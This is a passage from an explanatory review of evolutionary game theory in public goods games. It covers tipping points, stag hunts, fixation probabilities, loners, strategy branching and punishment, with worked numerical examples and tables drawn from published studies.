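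Archetti and Scheuring argue that such thresholds describe biology better than the linear game does. Many biological benefits follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. They show that such a curve usually produces almost the same mixture of contributors and non-contributors as a sharp threshold, unless the curve is nearly straight.

The coordination problem can disappear if players can make partial contributions. In *Impact of generalized benefit functions on the evolution of cooperation*, Chen, Szolnoki and colleagues (2012) study groups of five in which each player gives any fraction between 0 and 1, and an S-shaped curve turns the sum into a benefit. When the curve is steep and centred on a sum of 2.5, and a full contribution costs a tenth of the benefit, the group does best, by their formula, with a sum of about 3.1. All five can reach it by giving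 0.62 each, so the group doesn't have to settle who contributes and who abstains. In simulations on a grid, where players copied their neighbours, the population settled on a single level of contribution close to this optimum. With a very shallow curve, free-riding took over.

### Does coexistence solve the dilemma?

Archetti and Scheuring think biologists have made the survival of contributors look more mysterious than it is. If a benefit is nonlinear and contributing lowers fitness by a small enough amount, contributors and free-riders can coexist in randomly formed groups, without kinship, repeated meetings or any other way for contributors to find each other. Researchers who observe both types together should therefore not assume that one of those mechanisms is responsible. The argument is a sound explanation of why contributing persists, and it answers the first of the two questions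 about selection.

They are more careful about welfare, saying only that average fitness in the mixture can be close to its maximum. It is in the threshold example, at 0.859 out of a possible 0.95, but in the discounting example it is only 0.4 out of 1.5. Much of the difference comes from how much the first contribution returns to the contributor. In the discounting example it returns 1.2 for a cost of 1, so contributing stops being worthwhile almost as soon as anyone else does it. If r rises from 6 to 25, the first contribution returns five times its cost. The population still settles at a mixture, now with 66% contributors, but its average fitness is 8.0 out of a possible 8.69.

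Coexistence is a solution when contributors give up little compared with what they themselves get back. Otherwise, it mostly keeps contributors from going extinct. The proportion of free-riders is a poor measure of how much the group loses. In the discounting example, the group does best when two of its five members free-ride, and MacLean and colleagues found in 2010 that yeast also did best as a mixture of both types. Archetti and Scheuring accept that a nonlinear benefit alone leaves the population somewhat short of the optimum, and that some form of selection between groups is needed to move it closer.

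## If the best outcome is stable, will evolution reach it?

In the linear game, selection favours free-riders however many players contribute. With some other public goods, a player gains nothing by stopping once everyone contributes, but also gains nothing by being the first to start. *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* distinguishes altruism, which is hard to keep stable, from many forms of mutual benefit, which are hard to establish but stable afterwards.

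The usual model is the stag hunt. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (Pacheco, Santos and colleagues, 2009) traces it to the writings of Rousseau, Hobbes and Hume. Two hunters can each catch a hare alone, or they can catch a stag together. Half a stag is worth more than a hare, but a hunter who goes after a stag alone gets nothing. Hunting the stag corresponds to contributing. If both hunt stag or both hunt hare, neither gains by switching alone.

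### Tipping points in larger groups

Lionesses in Etosha National Park in Namibia hunt in a way that resembles a stag hunt with more than two players. Two of them drive the prey from the sides towards one or two others lying in wait. According to Pacheco and colleagues, this kind of hunt doesn't work with two lionesses, but works with three and even better with four. Their model adds a threshold to the linear public goods game. If too few players contribute, the group produces nothing and the contributors still lose what they contributed.

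The table applies their formulas to groups of five in which at least three must contribute, with c = 1 and a large well-mixed population. Contributors die out if their share of the population starts below the tipping point.

| r | Tipping point | Outcome above the tipping point | Average payoff there | Payoff if everyone contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | Free-riding wins from any start | 0 | 2 |
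| 4 | 41% | 82% contribute | 2.38 | 3 |
| 6 | 29% | Everyone contributes | 5 | 5 |

When r is 4 and exactly two partners contribute, a player who also contributes raises the group's output from 0 to 12 and receives 2.4 of it, which exceeds the cost of 1. If three or four partners already contribute, the player's contribution adds only 4 to the output and returns 0.8, so the player does better by free-riding. The population therefore settles at 82% contributors rather than 100%.

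With the same r but no threshold, contributors would die out from any starting point and everyone would end up with a payoff of 0. Groups with one or two contributors produce nothing under the threshold, but a population that starts with more than 41% contributors is much better off with it, because a player who stops contributing may lose the whole good.

This advantage can disappear in small populations. Pacheco and colleagues give an example with groups of ten, a threshold of five and r = 12. In a population of 20, selection favours contributors only when they make up about half the population. A lone free-rider among contributors is always in a group that meets the threshold, so full contribution is stable under the same condition as in the linear game, which here requires a population of more than 55.

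### A worked case

The mathematics is simplest when the public good requires everyone to contribute. Suppose there are three players, contributing reduces a player's payoff by 1, and each player receives b only if all three contribute. A free-rider always gets 0, while a contributor gets b − 1 if both partners contribute and −1 otherwise. If b is above 1, full contribution is best for the group, and no player gains by being the only one to stop contributing.

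When a share x of a large population contributes, a player's two partners are both contributors with probability x². A contributor's average payoff is therefore bx² − 1, which is positive only if x is above 1/√b. This tipping point is 82% if b is 1.5, 50% if b is 4 and 35% if b is 8. Under the replicator equation, a population can't cross this point, so one that starts with almost no contributors stays that way even if b is 100.

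Chance can carry a finite population from free-riding to full contribution. If mutations are rare, full contribution is the more common state when a mutant contributor is more likely to take over than a mutant free-rider. *Evolutionary games in the multiverse* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2010) shows how to compare these chances in a large population. Each strategy's payoffs are added up over every possible number of contributing partners, and the strategy with the larger total is more likely to take over. With 0, 1 and 2 contributing partners, a contributor's payoffs are −1, −1 and b − 1, which add up to b − 3. A free-rider's add up to 0, so contribution is the more common state only if b exceeds 3. Each number of partners has equal weight, as each contribution did in the weak-selection result for nonlinear returns.

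Whether a single contributor's chance of taking over exceeds 1/N is a separate question. The rule for this in games with more than two players comes from Kurokawa and Ihara (2009) and from Gokhale and Traulsen, as *Fixation in large populations* (2014) notes. Under weak selection, the payoffs for 0, 1 and 2 contributing partners now have weights of 3, 2 and 1. For a contributor, the weighted total is

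3 × (−1) + 2 × (−1) + 1 × (b − 1) = b − 6,

and for a free-rider it is again 0. Selection therefore favours a single contributor only if b exceeds 6. The first payoffs in the list have more weight because a mutant's descendants are always few at the start, and most such lineages die out before they become common. It is as if only one in six of a contributor's groups were complete, so that b/6 has to cover the cost of 1.

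By the same rule, selection favours the takeover of a population of contributors by a single free-rider only if b is below 2. When b is between 2 and 6, selection opposes both kinds of mutant. The exact results below are for a population of 100, with β = 0.01 and the imitation rule from the linear example.

| b | Chance that one contributor takes over | Chance that one free-rider takes over | Share of time everyone contributes | Long-run average payoff | Highest possible |
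|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.68% | 1.12% | 38% | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.83% | 0.61% | 58% | 1.73 | 3 |
| 8 | 1.06% | 0.21% | 83% | 5.82 | 7 |

In the middle row, selection opposes contributors by the 1/N test, because 0.83% is below 1%. The population still spends most of its time contributing, because free-riders find it even harder to take over. For long-run welfare, the comparison between the two chances matters more than either chance on its own. (In a population of 100, the exact thresholds are 3.06 and 6.12 rather than 3 and 6.)

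### The one-third rule

The second condition generalizes the one-third rule, a well-known result for two-player games. Traulsen and Hauert state that, in games where both strategies are stable and selection is weak, a mutant's chance of taking over exceeds 1/N if the tipping point for its strategy is below a third of the population. In a two-player version of the worked case, the tipping point is 1/b and the weighted total is b − 3, so the condition is met exactly when the tipping point is below a third. *Finite populations with frequency-dependent selection* (2012) reports an intuitive explanation from 2007, that over the course of an invasion an individual meets the resident type twice as often as its own.

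With more players, the condition no longer corresponds to a tipping point of one third. For a good that requires all n members to contribute, the two conditions are b > n and b > n(n + 1)/2.

| Group size | Full contribution is the more common state if b exceeds | Selection favours a single contributor if b exceeds | Tipping point at the value in the third column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 33% |
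| 3 | 3 | 6 | 41% |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 51% |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 64% |

Full contribution is stable in every row once b exceeds 1. But in groups of ten, free-riding is still the more common state when the benefit is 9 and the cost is 1, even though everyone would earn 8 if all contributed. The benefit needed to make contribution more common rises with group size because a group in which everyone contributes becomes less likely.

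### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Economists call a stable outcome **payoff-dominant** if everyone earns more in it than in any other stable outcome. In a two-player game, a strategy is **risk-dominant** if it does better against a partner who is equally likely to play either strategy. In the worked case with two players and b = 1.5, full contribution is payoff-dominant, because each player earns 0.5 instead of 0. But against a partner who contributes half the time, a contributor averages −0.25 and a free-rider 0, so free-riding is risk-dominant. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) describes the uncooperative outcome of the stag hunt as the risk-dominant one, but that depends on the payoffs. If b were 3, full contribution would still be payoff-dominant, and contributing would also be risk-dominant.

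Risk dominance can be extended to three players in more than one way. Gokhale and Traulsen (2014), in *Evolutionary multiplayer games*, give equal weight to every possible number of contributing partners, which makes contribution risk-dominant when b exceeds 3. If each partner instead contributes independently with probability one half, both contribute a quarter of the time, and b must exceed 4. When b is between 3 and 4, contribution can be the more common state even though its tipping point is above 50%.

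### When rare mistakes select the safer outcome

Early work on the long-run behaviour of such populations suggested that risk dominance usually prevails over payoff dominance. *Equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching of players* (Miękisz) compares two of the main models. In the first, by Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), each player receives its average payoff against everyone else in the population. The strategy with the higher average payoff becomes more common, but players occasionally switch strategies by mistake.

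With two players, b = 1.5 and a population of 100, a population of free-riders moves to contribution only if at least 68 players switch by mistake. Only 34 mistakes are needed to move a population of contributors to free-riding. As mistakes become rarer, 68 at about the same time become far less likely than 34, so the population spends almost all its time free-riding. Free-riding is then **stochastically stable**, which means that the share of time the population spends there does not vanish as the rate of mistakes approaches zero.

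Young (1993) reached the same conclusion from different assumptions. His players respond as well as they can to incomplete information about what others did in the past, and occasionally make mistakes. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) summarises his prediction that the risk-dominant equilibrium prevails in two-player games with two strategies and two strict equilibria. Both results imply that an outcome with higher welfare can be stable and still almost never occur.

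### When imitation selects the better outcome

Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, reached the opposite conclusion by changing how players earn their payoffs. Each player meets one random partner before the next round of copying, and players compare how well each strategy actually did in those meetings. The payoff-dominant outcome then prevails as mistakes become rare.

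If two players in the same population of 100 free-riders contribute by mistake, random pairing puts them together with probability 1/99. When that happens, both earn 0.5 and everyone else earns 0, so contributing has the higher average payoff. If all players then copy the more successful strategy, the whole population contributes.

Full free-riding can end after two mistakes, but returning to it from full contribution takes far more. A free-rider earns 0 whoever its partner is, so free-riding looks better only if contributors' average payoff falls below 0. This takes at least 26 free-riders, even if every one of them happens to meet a contributor, so full contribution survives most bad luck.

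Kandori, Mailath and Rob also let the strategy with the higher average payoff spread. The important difference between the two models is whether that average covers all possible partners or only the partners players actually met. An average over all partners would count the two contributors' many possible failures as well as their one success. *Altruistic behavior pays, or the importance of fluctuations in evolutionary game theory* found a similar sensitivity in simulations of a stag hunt, where the number of games played before each update affected which strategy took over.

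Robson and Vega-Redondo's result depends on how the population updates. Miękisz shows that if only one player can change strategy at a time and the rate of mistakes stays fixed, a large enough population mostly plays the risk-dominant strategy again. With many pairings, average payoffs come close to their expected values, so lucky pairings can no longer move the population to the payoff-dominant strategy. If everyone updates simultaneously, the payoff-dominant strategy still prevails in a large population, because one round of lucky pairings can convert everyone at once.

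The outcome also depends on how mistake rates differ between states. According to *Coalitional stochastic stability*, Bergin and Lipman (1996) proved that suitable mistake rates can select any stable outcome. For example, if free-riders experiment much more often than contributors, a population may leave free-riding sooner than it would leave contribution, even though leaving free-riding takes more mistakes. Rare mistakes favour risk dominance only if they are about equally likely in every state, and nothing in biology or human behaviour guarantees that.

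A population may take so long to reach its predicted long-run state that no one will observe it. Ellison made this general point about waiting times in 1993. In the three-player case with b = 4 and N = 100, but with β = 1 instead of 0.01, the population contributes almost all the time in the long run. But a single contributor among free-riders takes over with a probability of only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so a population that starts with free-riders would need, on average, thousands of trillions of such mutants before one took over. The population reaches the better outcome much faster in Robson and Vega-Redondo's model, because it needs so few mistakes to get there.

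### Copying more successful groups

A population divided into groups has another way across the tipping point. Different groups may settle on different stable outcomes through chance or history, and groups with worse outcomes may then copy those with better ones. The Cultural Evolution Society describes this in its teaching material as a form of selection on groups, and cites Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. They developed the argument in papers published in 1990 and 2002, and in the second they argued that norms that benefit a group can spread quickly in this way.

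A simple version uses the three-player game with b = 4, played within two large neighbouring communities. At the start, everyone in one community contributes and earns 3, while everyone in the other free-rides and earns 0. Suppose people copy those who earn more, at a rate proportional to the difference, and usually compare themselves with members of their own community. If free-riders make more than about 6% of their comparisons with the contributing neighbours, their community crosses the 50% tipping point and ends up contributing too. The contributors don't copy the free-riders, who earn less.

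The first people to copy the neighbours lose by it, because a contributor surrounded by free-riders earns −1. They lack the partners who make the behaviour succeed next door. The argument therefore holds only if people imitate success rather than work out what would earn them more in their own community. They must also see enough of their neighbours' success to keep copying until their community passes the tipping point.

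Group selection can be weaker here than it must be for altruism to evolve. In the linear game, a contributing group declines once it contains a single free-rider, so competition between groups has to outpace selection within them, as in Wynne-Edwards's argument. In the game with b = 4, a few free-riders who join a contributing community do worse than its members, so the members don't copy them. Selection within each community keeps the communities different, so even slow copying between them can have an effect. Groups also don't have to die out, because their members can change their behaviour.

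Whether this counts as group selection depends partly on how the term is defined. Collins (2012), in *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, complains that Boyd and Richerson divide selection into within-group and between-group parts but then make little practical use of the division. In the example, individuals do all the copying, and above the tipping point selection within a community favours contributors. Differences between groups still matter because the free-riders would have nobody better off to copy without a contributing community next door.

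Copying can only spread outcomes that groups can maintain. In the earlier game with groups of five, a threshold of three and r = 4, a community could maintain the mixture with 82% contributors, which has an average payoff of 2.38, and its neighbours could come to copy that mixture. A community in which everyone contributed would average 3, but a few free-riders would start moving it back towards the mixture.

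## What changes when players can randomise, opt out or respond to others?

In most of the games so far, a player either always contributes or never does. An ESS is stable only against the alternatives a model allows, so adding strategies can change which behaviour spreads and how well the population does. In the running case (n = 5, r = 3, c = 1), free-riding is an ESS when contributing is the only alternative. If players can also leave the game and earn 1 elsewhere, free-riding is no longer stable, because free-riders who meet only each other earn 0.

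### Contributing some of the time

In the discounting game with r = 6 and w = 0.5, a large population settles at about 9% contributors and an average payoff of 0.4. The average payoff is the same if every player instead contributes 9% of the time. *Well-mixed populations* (Hauert, 2004) shows that in two-player games, the probability of contributing evolves to the same value as the share of pure contributors. When free-riding always gives a higher payoff, both the probability and the share fall to zero.

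The two populations differ in stability. When everyone contributes 9% of the time, contributing and free-riding have equal payoffs, so a rare mutant with any other probability of contributing does as well as everyone else. If mutants who contribute more often become common, the payoff from contributing falls and they become rarer. Selection therefore holds the average contribution rate at 9% but has little effect on who contributes. In a population of 100 with nine pure contributors, all nine could disappear by chance, and only a mutation would bring them back. A population of identical mixers avoids this risk because it has no minority type.

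In *Mixed strategy under generalized public goods games*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2015) calculated the probability of contributing that evolves in a finite population when mutations are small. A player's own contribution must return, on average, (N − 1)/(N − n) times its cost, because part of the benefit goes to the player's rivals. For the discounting game, their formula gives the following values.

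| Population size (N) | Probability of contributing that evolves | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 1.7% | 0.08 |
| 100 | 6.9% | 0.32 |
| Very large | 8.9% | 0.40 |

If everyone contributed with probability 72%, the best shared value, the average payoff would be 1.42 at any population size. But contributing disappears in populations of 25 or fewer. When the group is the whole population, contributing disappears whatever the shape of the benefit, as it did for pure strategies.

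In larger populations, the outcome depends on the shape of the benefit. If each contribution adds less than the last, at most one intermediate probability of contributing is stable, and if there is one, the population moves to it from any starting point. If each contribution adds more than the last, an intermediate probability can only be a tipping point. S-shaped benefits can produce both a stable intermediate probability and a tipping point in the same game, but only in groups of more than two. Zhang and colleagues also found that if returns rise steeply enough to keep full contribution stable but then flatten for a while, contribution can fall to zero and stay there after the steep returns come back.

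### Contributing more or less

A player who contributes the full amount half the time incurs half the full cost on average, but one who always contributes half the amount may incur more or less than half. This difference can split a population into two groups.

In *The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors*, Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback (2004) studied pairs of players who can each contribute any amount up to a maximum and who benefit from their own contributions. EvoLudo, Hauert's collection of interactive tutorials, explains the simplest version, in which benefits and costs are both quadratic. For example, suppose each player can contribute between 0 and 1. If the contributions add up to s, each player receives 5s − s², and contributing x costs a player 4.5x − 1.5x². Both curves level off as contributions rise. A player's first half-unit costs 1.875 and the second costs 1.125.

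If everyone contributes the same amount and mutations are small, a mutant whose contribution is slightly closer to 0.5 does better than the rest, so the population moves to 0.5. Everyone there earns 2.125, but a mutant that contributes either nothing or 1 would earn 2.25. Any other contribution would also earn more than 0.5 does, so the population splits into two branches, a process called **evolutionary branching**. The branches move apart until half the population contributes 1 and half contributes nothing.

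| Population | Average contribution | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.125 |
| Half contribute 1, half contribute 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Everyone contributes 1 | 1 | 3 |

Branching explains how the two types that most models assume can arise, but it doesn't bring the population closer to its optimum, and in this example it slightly lowers the average payoff. EvoLudo likewise notes that in its own example the population branches at a contribution far from the one that would maximise its payoff.

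With quadratic curves, branching requires the cost curve to bend more than the benefit curve, but less than twice as much. If the cost curve bends less than the benefit curve, the population can settle at an intermediate contribution. Zhang and colleagues never found branching among players who randomise because a player's average payoff changes linearly with its own probability of contributing, so an extreme strategy gains nothing from how the cost curve bends.

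These calculations assume that a mutant which does badly while rare will die out. Molina and Earn (2021), in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, show that this assumption can fail in a population of any finite size. If benefits accelerate, mutants can do worse than the rest of the population when there are few of them but better when there are more, because they then meet each other more often. Selection can therefore oppose the mutants at first and still raise their fixation probability above 1/N. This also requires costs to accelerate by nearly the same amount as benefits. With groups of five in a population of 100, the cost curve can bend at most about 8% more than the benefit curve, after a small correction for population size.

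### The cycle of contributors, free-riders and loners

In *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002) let players stay out of the game. A **loner** takes a fixed payoff σ instead, which is more than each player earns when everyone free-rides and less than each earns when everyone contributes. In the running case σ must lie between 0 and 2, and the examples below use 1. Five players are picked at random, the loners among them decline, and the rest share the public good. If only one player remains, that player also gets σ. Players choose their strategies in advance and know nothing about their partners.

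Each type can replace one of the others:

- When most players contribute, groups are large and a free-rider earns 0.4 more than a contributor, so free-riders spread.
- When most players free-ride, they earn almost nothing, while loners earn 1, so loners spread.
- When most players are loners, most games that take place have only two or three participants. Contributors then do better on average than both free-riders and loners, so they spread and the cycle starts again.

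Contributing does better than free-riding in the last case because fewer people share the return. A contributor gets back 3/5 of each unit it contributes in a group of five, but 3/2 in a pair. It still earns 1 less than any free-rider in its own group, but contributors earn more on average across all groups, as in the discounting game. Sasaki, Okada and Unemi calculated in *Evolution of cooperation in public goods games with probabilistic participation* that this happens once loners make up about 46% of the population.

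| Share of loners | Average participants in a player's group, including itself | Free-rider's lead over a contributor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 4.2 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 60% | 2.6 | −0.12 |
| 80% | 1.8 | −0.20 |

The cycle requires r > 2, because the smallest group that can play is a pair, in which contributing returns r/2. If r is 2 or less, contributors appear only in brief bursts and the population always returns to loners.

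Under the replicator equation, the shares of the three types keep cycling around a point with about 27% contributors, 27% free-riders and 46% loners. In Hauert (2003), *Volunteering in Public Goods games*, the population settles at that point if players always switch to the best strategy available. In a finite population that follows the replicator rule, the cycles grow until only one type is left. The survivors are usually loners, according to Hauert (2005), another part of *Volunteering in Public Goods games*.

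### Does the population gain from the cycle?

Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2001), in *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games*, proved that all three types earn the same average payoff over a full cycle, equal to the loners' payoff σ. Under the replicator equation, the loners' share grows at a rate equal to σ minus the population's average payoff. That share returns to its starting value after a full cycle, so the population's payoff must average σ over the cycle.

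In the running example, the population's average payoff is 1. It would be 0 if everyone had to play, and 2 if everyone played and contributed. Loners also earn 1 without any public good, so although contributors survive indefinitely, the population is no better off than if everyone opted out.

A more productive public good doesn't raise the average payoff, but a better outside option does. If r rises from 3 to 4, the central point still has about 27% contributors, but free-riders rise from 27% to 53% and the average payoff stays at 1. Raising σ from 1 to 1.5 increases the contributors' share to 40% and the average payoff to 1.5, the new value of the outside option. On a grid, where players meet and copy only their neighbours, Hauert and colleagues found that the average payoff could even fall below σ when r was low, which means the population would have done better if everyone had opted out.

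The equality is a property of the replicator equation and need not hold in other models. In a finite population with rare mutations and very strong selection, where players copy anyone who earns more, free-riders replace contributors and loners replace free-riders. A single contributor among loners has nobody to play with and earns 1 like everyone else, so half the time it disappears before it gains a partner. The population therefore spends twice as long with loners as with either of the other types, and its average payoff is (r − 1)/4 + σ/2. That happens to be 1 when r is 3, but it is 1.25 when r is 4, a small gain compared with the 3 that full contribution would give.

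Hauert and colleagues also mention a few experiments in which social welfare rose when people could decline to play a prisoner's dilemma. This agrees with the model, which predicts a gain over compulsory play. To find out whether the public good itself adds anything, an experimenter would have to compare the players' earnings with what they would get if nobody played.

### Joining some of the time

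When a population includes pure loners, who always opt out, their fixed payoff determines the average payoff. In *Probabilistic participation in public goods games* (2007), Tatsuya Sasaki, Isamu Okada and Tatsuo Unemi instead let contributors and free-riders each join only some of the games they are offered. They found that the two types could then settle at a stable mixture that gives a higher payoff than opting out.

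For example, suppose contributors join 20% of the time, free-riders join 40% of the time and no other types exist. With r = 3 and σ = 1, the population settles at about 87% contributors from any starting mixture, and both types earn 1.08. A pure loner would earn only 1 and can't invade. Contributing is worthwhile because everyone usually stays away, which keeps groups small.

The gain depends on keeping other strategies out. A mutant that always joined and contributed would earn about 1.40 and spread, making groups larger and bringing the dilemma back. Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues (2015), in *Unchecked strategy diversification and collapse in continuous voluntary public good games*, let both the amount contributed and the probability of joining evolve freely. In the running case, the balance point is a contribution of 0.5 and a 54% chance of joining, where by their formula a population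 earns exactly 1, the same as a population of loners.

In their simulations of 10,000 players, the population did not stay there. It first circled the balance point, then came so close to it that selection became very weak and players' strategies drifted apart. The resulting variety lasted only while players who contributed more also joined less often. In one run, the population split into near-full contributors and near-complete free-riders for more than 30,000 steps. Eventually one cluster died out by chance, the remaining variety collapsed, and the process began again.

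Restricting whom players copy can stabilise behaviour without raising payoffs. Bousseyroux, Zérah and Benzaquen (2025), in *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation*, divided a population into two parts whose members all play together but copy only within their own part. The shares of the three types then often settle instead of cycling, provided neither part starts out dominated by one strategy. When they settle, the shares in the whole population match those at the centre of the original cycle, and every type still earns σ.

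Players may also miss a game through no choice of their own. *Evolution of Cooperation in Public Goods Games with Stochastic Opting-Out* (2018) studies finite populations in which each player has a fixed chance of being unable to take part. The table of loners suggests what happens in a large population. If absence exceeds 46%, groups are usually small enough for contributing to raise a player's own payoff. At 50%, contributors take over and the average payoff is 0.94, even if absent players and players without a partner get nothing, compared with 0 if everyone could always play. The advantage would not last if attendance could evolve, because players who came more often would earn more, and attendance would rise until groups were large enough for free-riders to do better again.

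### Choosing where to contribute

*Freedom to choose between public resources promotes cooperation* (Salahshour, 2021) replaces the fixed payoff with a second public good. In one case, groups of ten choose between goods with synergy factors of 4.4 and 2.8. Free-riders crowd into the more productive good and lower its payoff, so contributors can do better in the other. Once enough contributors have moved, free-riders follow, and the population cycles.

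No option has a fixed payoff here, so the average payoff isn't tied to an outside income. Each contribution adds a net 3.4 to the total payoff in the better good and 1.8 in the poorer one, so the population gains when contributors survive. Contribution is most common when the two goods are about equally productive. Improving only one good can reduce contribution, because it is then harder for contributors to make the poorer good more profitable than the other.

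In *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nakamaru and Yokoyama (2014) simulated players who knew each other's reputations. Contribution did not last when anyone could join a group, but it did when every existing member had to approve a newcomer. *The take it or leave it option allows small penalties* reports that institutions can overcome free-riding with smaller penalties when players can opt out.

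### Responding to what others did

When the same group plays repeatedly, players can make their contributions depend on what others did before. In a pair, a contributor can respond to a free-rider by no longer contributing, which harms only the free-rider. Hauert and colleagues point out that in a larger group this also harms the other contributors. If a member of a group of five stops contributing because one of the other four is free-riding, three-quarters of the harm falls on contributors.

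*Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game* (Choi and Huhh, 2021) studies strategies in which players respond only to the number of contributors in the previous round, so they don't need to know who free-rode. Under the strictest of these strategies, a player contributes in the first round and afterwards only if all the other members contributed in the previous round.

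Once everyone is strict, strict players easily keep free-riders out. A free-rider among them earns 2.4 in the first round and nothing afterwards, while a strict player in an all-strict group earns 2 every round, so the strict player does better if the chance of another round is above 1/6. Strict players have much more difficulty becoming common, because a single free-rider ends contribution in the whole group. With r = 3 and an average of 100 rounds, strict players in randomly formed groups of five must make up 21% of the population before they earn more than free-riders. The threshold rises to 53% in groups of ten and 75% in groups of 20.

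Even a population of strict players isn't safe from free-riders in the long run. As long as nobody free-rides, players who would tolerate a free-rider behave exactly like strict ones and earn the same, so tolerant players can become more common by chance. Once there are enough of them, free-riders can invade.

### How mistakes change the result

Mistakes shorten the time that strict players keep contributing, especially in larger groups. If each contributor fails to contribute 1% of the time, the average falls from 100 rounds to about 17 in a group of five and about five in a group of 20.

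But mistakes also separate strategies that would otherwise behave the same. After one mistake, strict players stop contributing, and a tolerant player among them keeps contributing alone and loses 0.4. Selection now removes tolerant players, so they can't accumulate by drift. Choi and Huhh show that mistakes can make the tolerant strategies stable too, if the game goes on long enough.

In the running case, suppose tolerant players keep contributing after a round with one missing contribution but stop for good after a round with two. A free-rider already accounts for one missing contribution every round, so a single mistake by anyone else in its group ends contribution. In a group without a free-rider, contribution ends only when two members make a mistake in the same round. With an average of 100 rounds, the total payoffs are as follows.

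| The other four players | The player | Payoff without mistakes | Payoff with 1% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 200 | 34 |
| Strict | Free-rider | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Tolerate one missing contribution | Tolerates one missing contribution | 200 | 180 |
| Tolerate one missing contribution | Free-rider | 240 | 48 |

Without mistakes, a free-rider does better than the tolerant players it joins, but with mistakes it does much worse than it would by cooperating. Both the strict and the tolerant strategy can then resist free-riders, but a tolerant population earns 180 of a possible 200 and a strict one only 34, so stability alone is again a poor guide to welfare. Choi and Huhh suggest that the rate of mistakes can help determine which stable strategy prevails.

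### Never falling behind a co-player

Yohsuke Murase and Seung Ki Baek looked for strategies that sustain full contribution despite occasional mistakes and never earn less than any co-player in the long run. Group members share the public good equally, so a player does not fall behind if, over time, it contributes no more often than any other member. It is difficult to do this and still return to full contribution after a mistake.

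*Seven rules to avoid the tragedy of the commons* (2018) reports a search of the possible strategies for groups of three, which found some that work with a memory of three rounds. It also proves that in a group of n players, any such strategy must remember at least n rounds. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (2021) gives a strategy for groups of any size that remembers 2n − 1 rounds. A player using it contributes if everyone has been contributing, accepts retaliation after its own mistake, retaliates when others free-ride, and takes any opportunity to restore full contribution. In all other situations it free-rides.

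When mistakes are rare, a group in which everyone follows these rules earns close to the maximum, which is 2 per player per round in the running case. The rules also prevent free-riders from spreading through spite in small populations. Even if the group is the whole population, selection can't favour any mutant, because none can earn more than the players who follow the rules.

Murase and Baek's strategy requires more memory than Choi and Huhh's strategies, which use only the number of contributors in the last round, whatever the group size. Murase and Baek's players must also know who contributed, because they treat their own mistakes differently from other people's. In a group of five, their general strategy uses nine rounds of five decisions each, or 45 decisions in all, and even the theoretical minimum of five rounds would mean 25. The strategy did well in their evolutionary simulations,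 which covered groups of two and three.

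## Do punishment and reward raise welfare, or only contributions?

Punishment lowers only the free-rider's payoff, unlike withdrawing one's own contribution. Rewards raise the contributors' payoffs. Both can make contributors more common, but both usually have costs, so a population can contribute more and still earn less.

### How large must a fine be?

In a large population playing the linear game, a fine F on every free-rider has to outweigh the free-rider's lead of c − rc/n. Contributors therefore do better when

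F > c(1 − r/n),

which is 0.4 in the running case. Because the gap is the same at every mix, a larger fine makes contributors spread from any starting share, and a smaller one only slows their decline. The fine has to exceed 0.42 in a population of 100 and 0.67 in a population of ten. A reward of the same size for each contributor closes the gap equally well.

The fine can be much smaller than the benefit it produces, since each free-rider who starts contributing adds 2 to the group's total. Once everyone contributes, nobody is fined and each player earns the full 2. Players earn less on average if free-riders keep appearing, if maintaining the threat reduces payoffs, or if contributors are fined by mistake.

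### Who pays for the punishment?

The players themselves may punish free-riders. Suppose each punisher in the running case contributes, then spends 0.05 for each free-rider in its group to lower that free-rider's payoff by 0.15. A free-rider among four punishers loses 0.6, so it earns 1.8, less than the 2 it would earn by contributing. Rare free-riders therefore can't spread in a large population of punishers.

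But a contributor who never punishes benefits just as much from the deterrence and saves 0.05 for each free-rider it meets. This is the **second-order free-rider problem**. As *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* explains, punishing is itself a collective act that others can free-ride on. When there are no free-riders to punish, both kinds of contributor earn the same, so their shares drift by chance. In the example, if fewer than two-thirds of the players punish, a free-rider's average fine drops below 0.4 and free-riding can spread again.

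Punishment is also hard to establish. A lone punisher in a group of free-riders loses 0.4 by contributing and another 0.2 by punishing the other four.

One answer is to let players opt out. Scientific American's *The Roots of Punishment* describes a 2007 model by Hauert, Karl Sigmund and colleagues with contributors, free-riders and punishers. The model also includes loners, who don't join the game. *The EVOLUTION of MORALITY* (2008) cites it as a sign that the freedom not to join may have been critical to how cooperation based on punishment began.

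A population of 100 with rare mutations and very strong selection, in which loners earn 1, shows why. As before, free-riders replace contributors and loners replace free-riders. But punishers now replace loners as often as ordinary contributors do, and neither free-riders nor loners can invade a population of punishers. Punishers are replaced only when a contributor who doesn't punish takes over by drift, which happens to one such mutant in 100. As a result, the population consists entirely of punishers 94% of the time and earns 1.94 on average. It would earn 1 with loners but no punishers, and nothing if everyone had to play.

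This result assumes that all punishers contribute and punish only free-riders. If loners could fine anyone who joined the game, they could keep contributors from becoming established.

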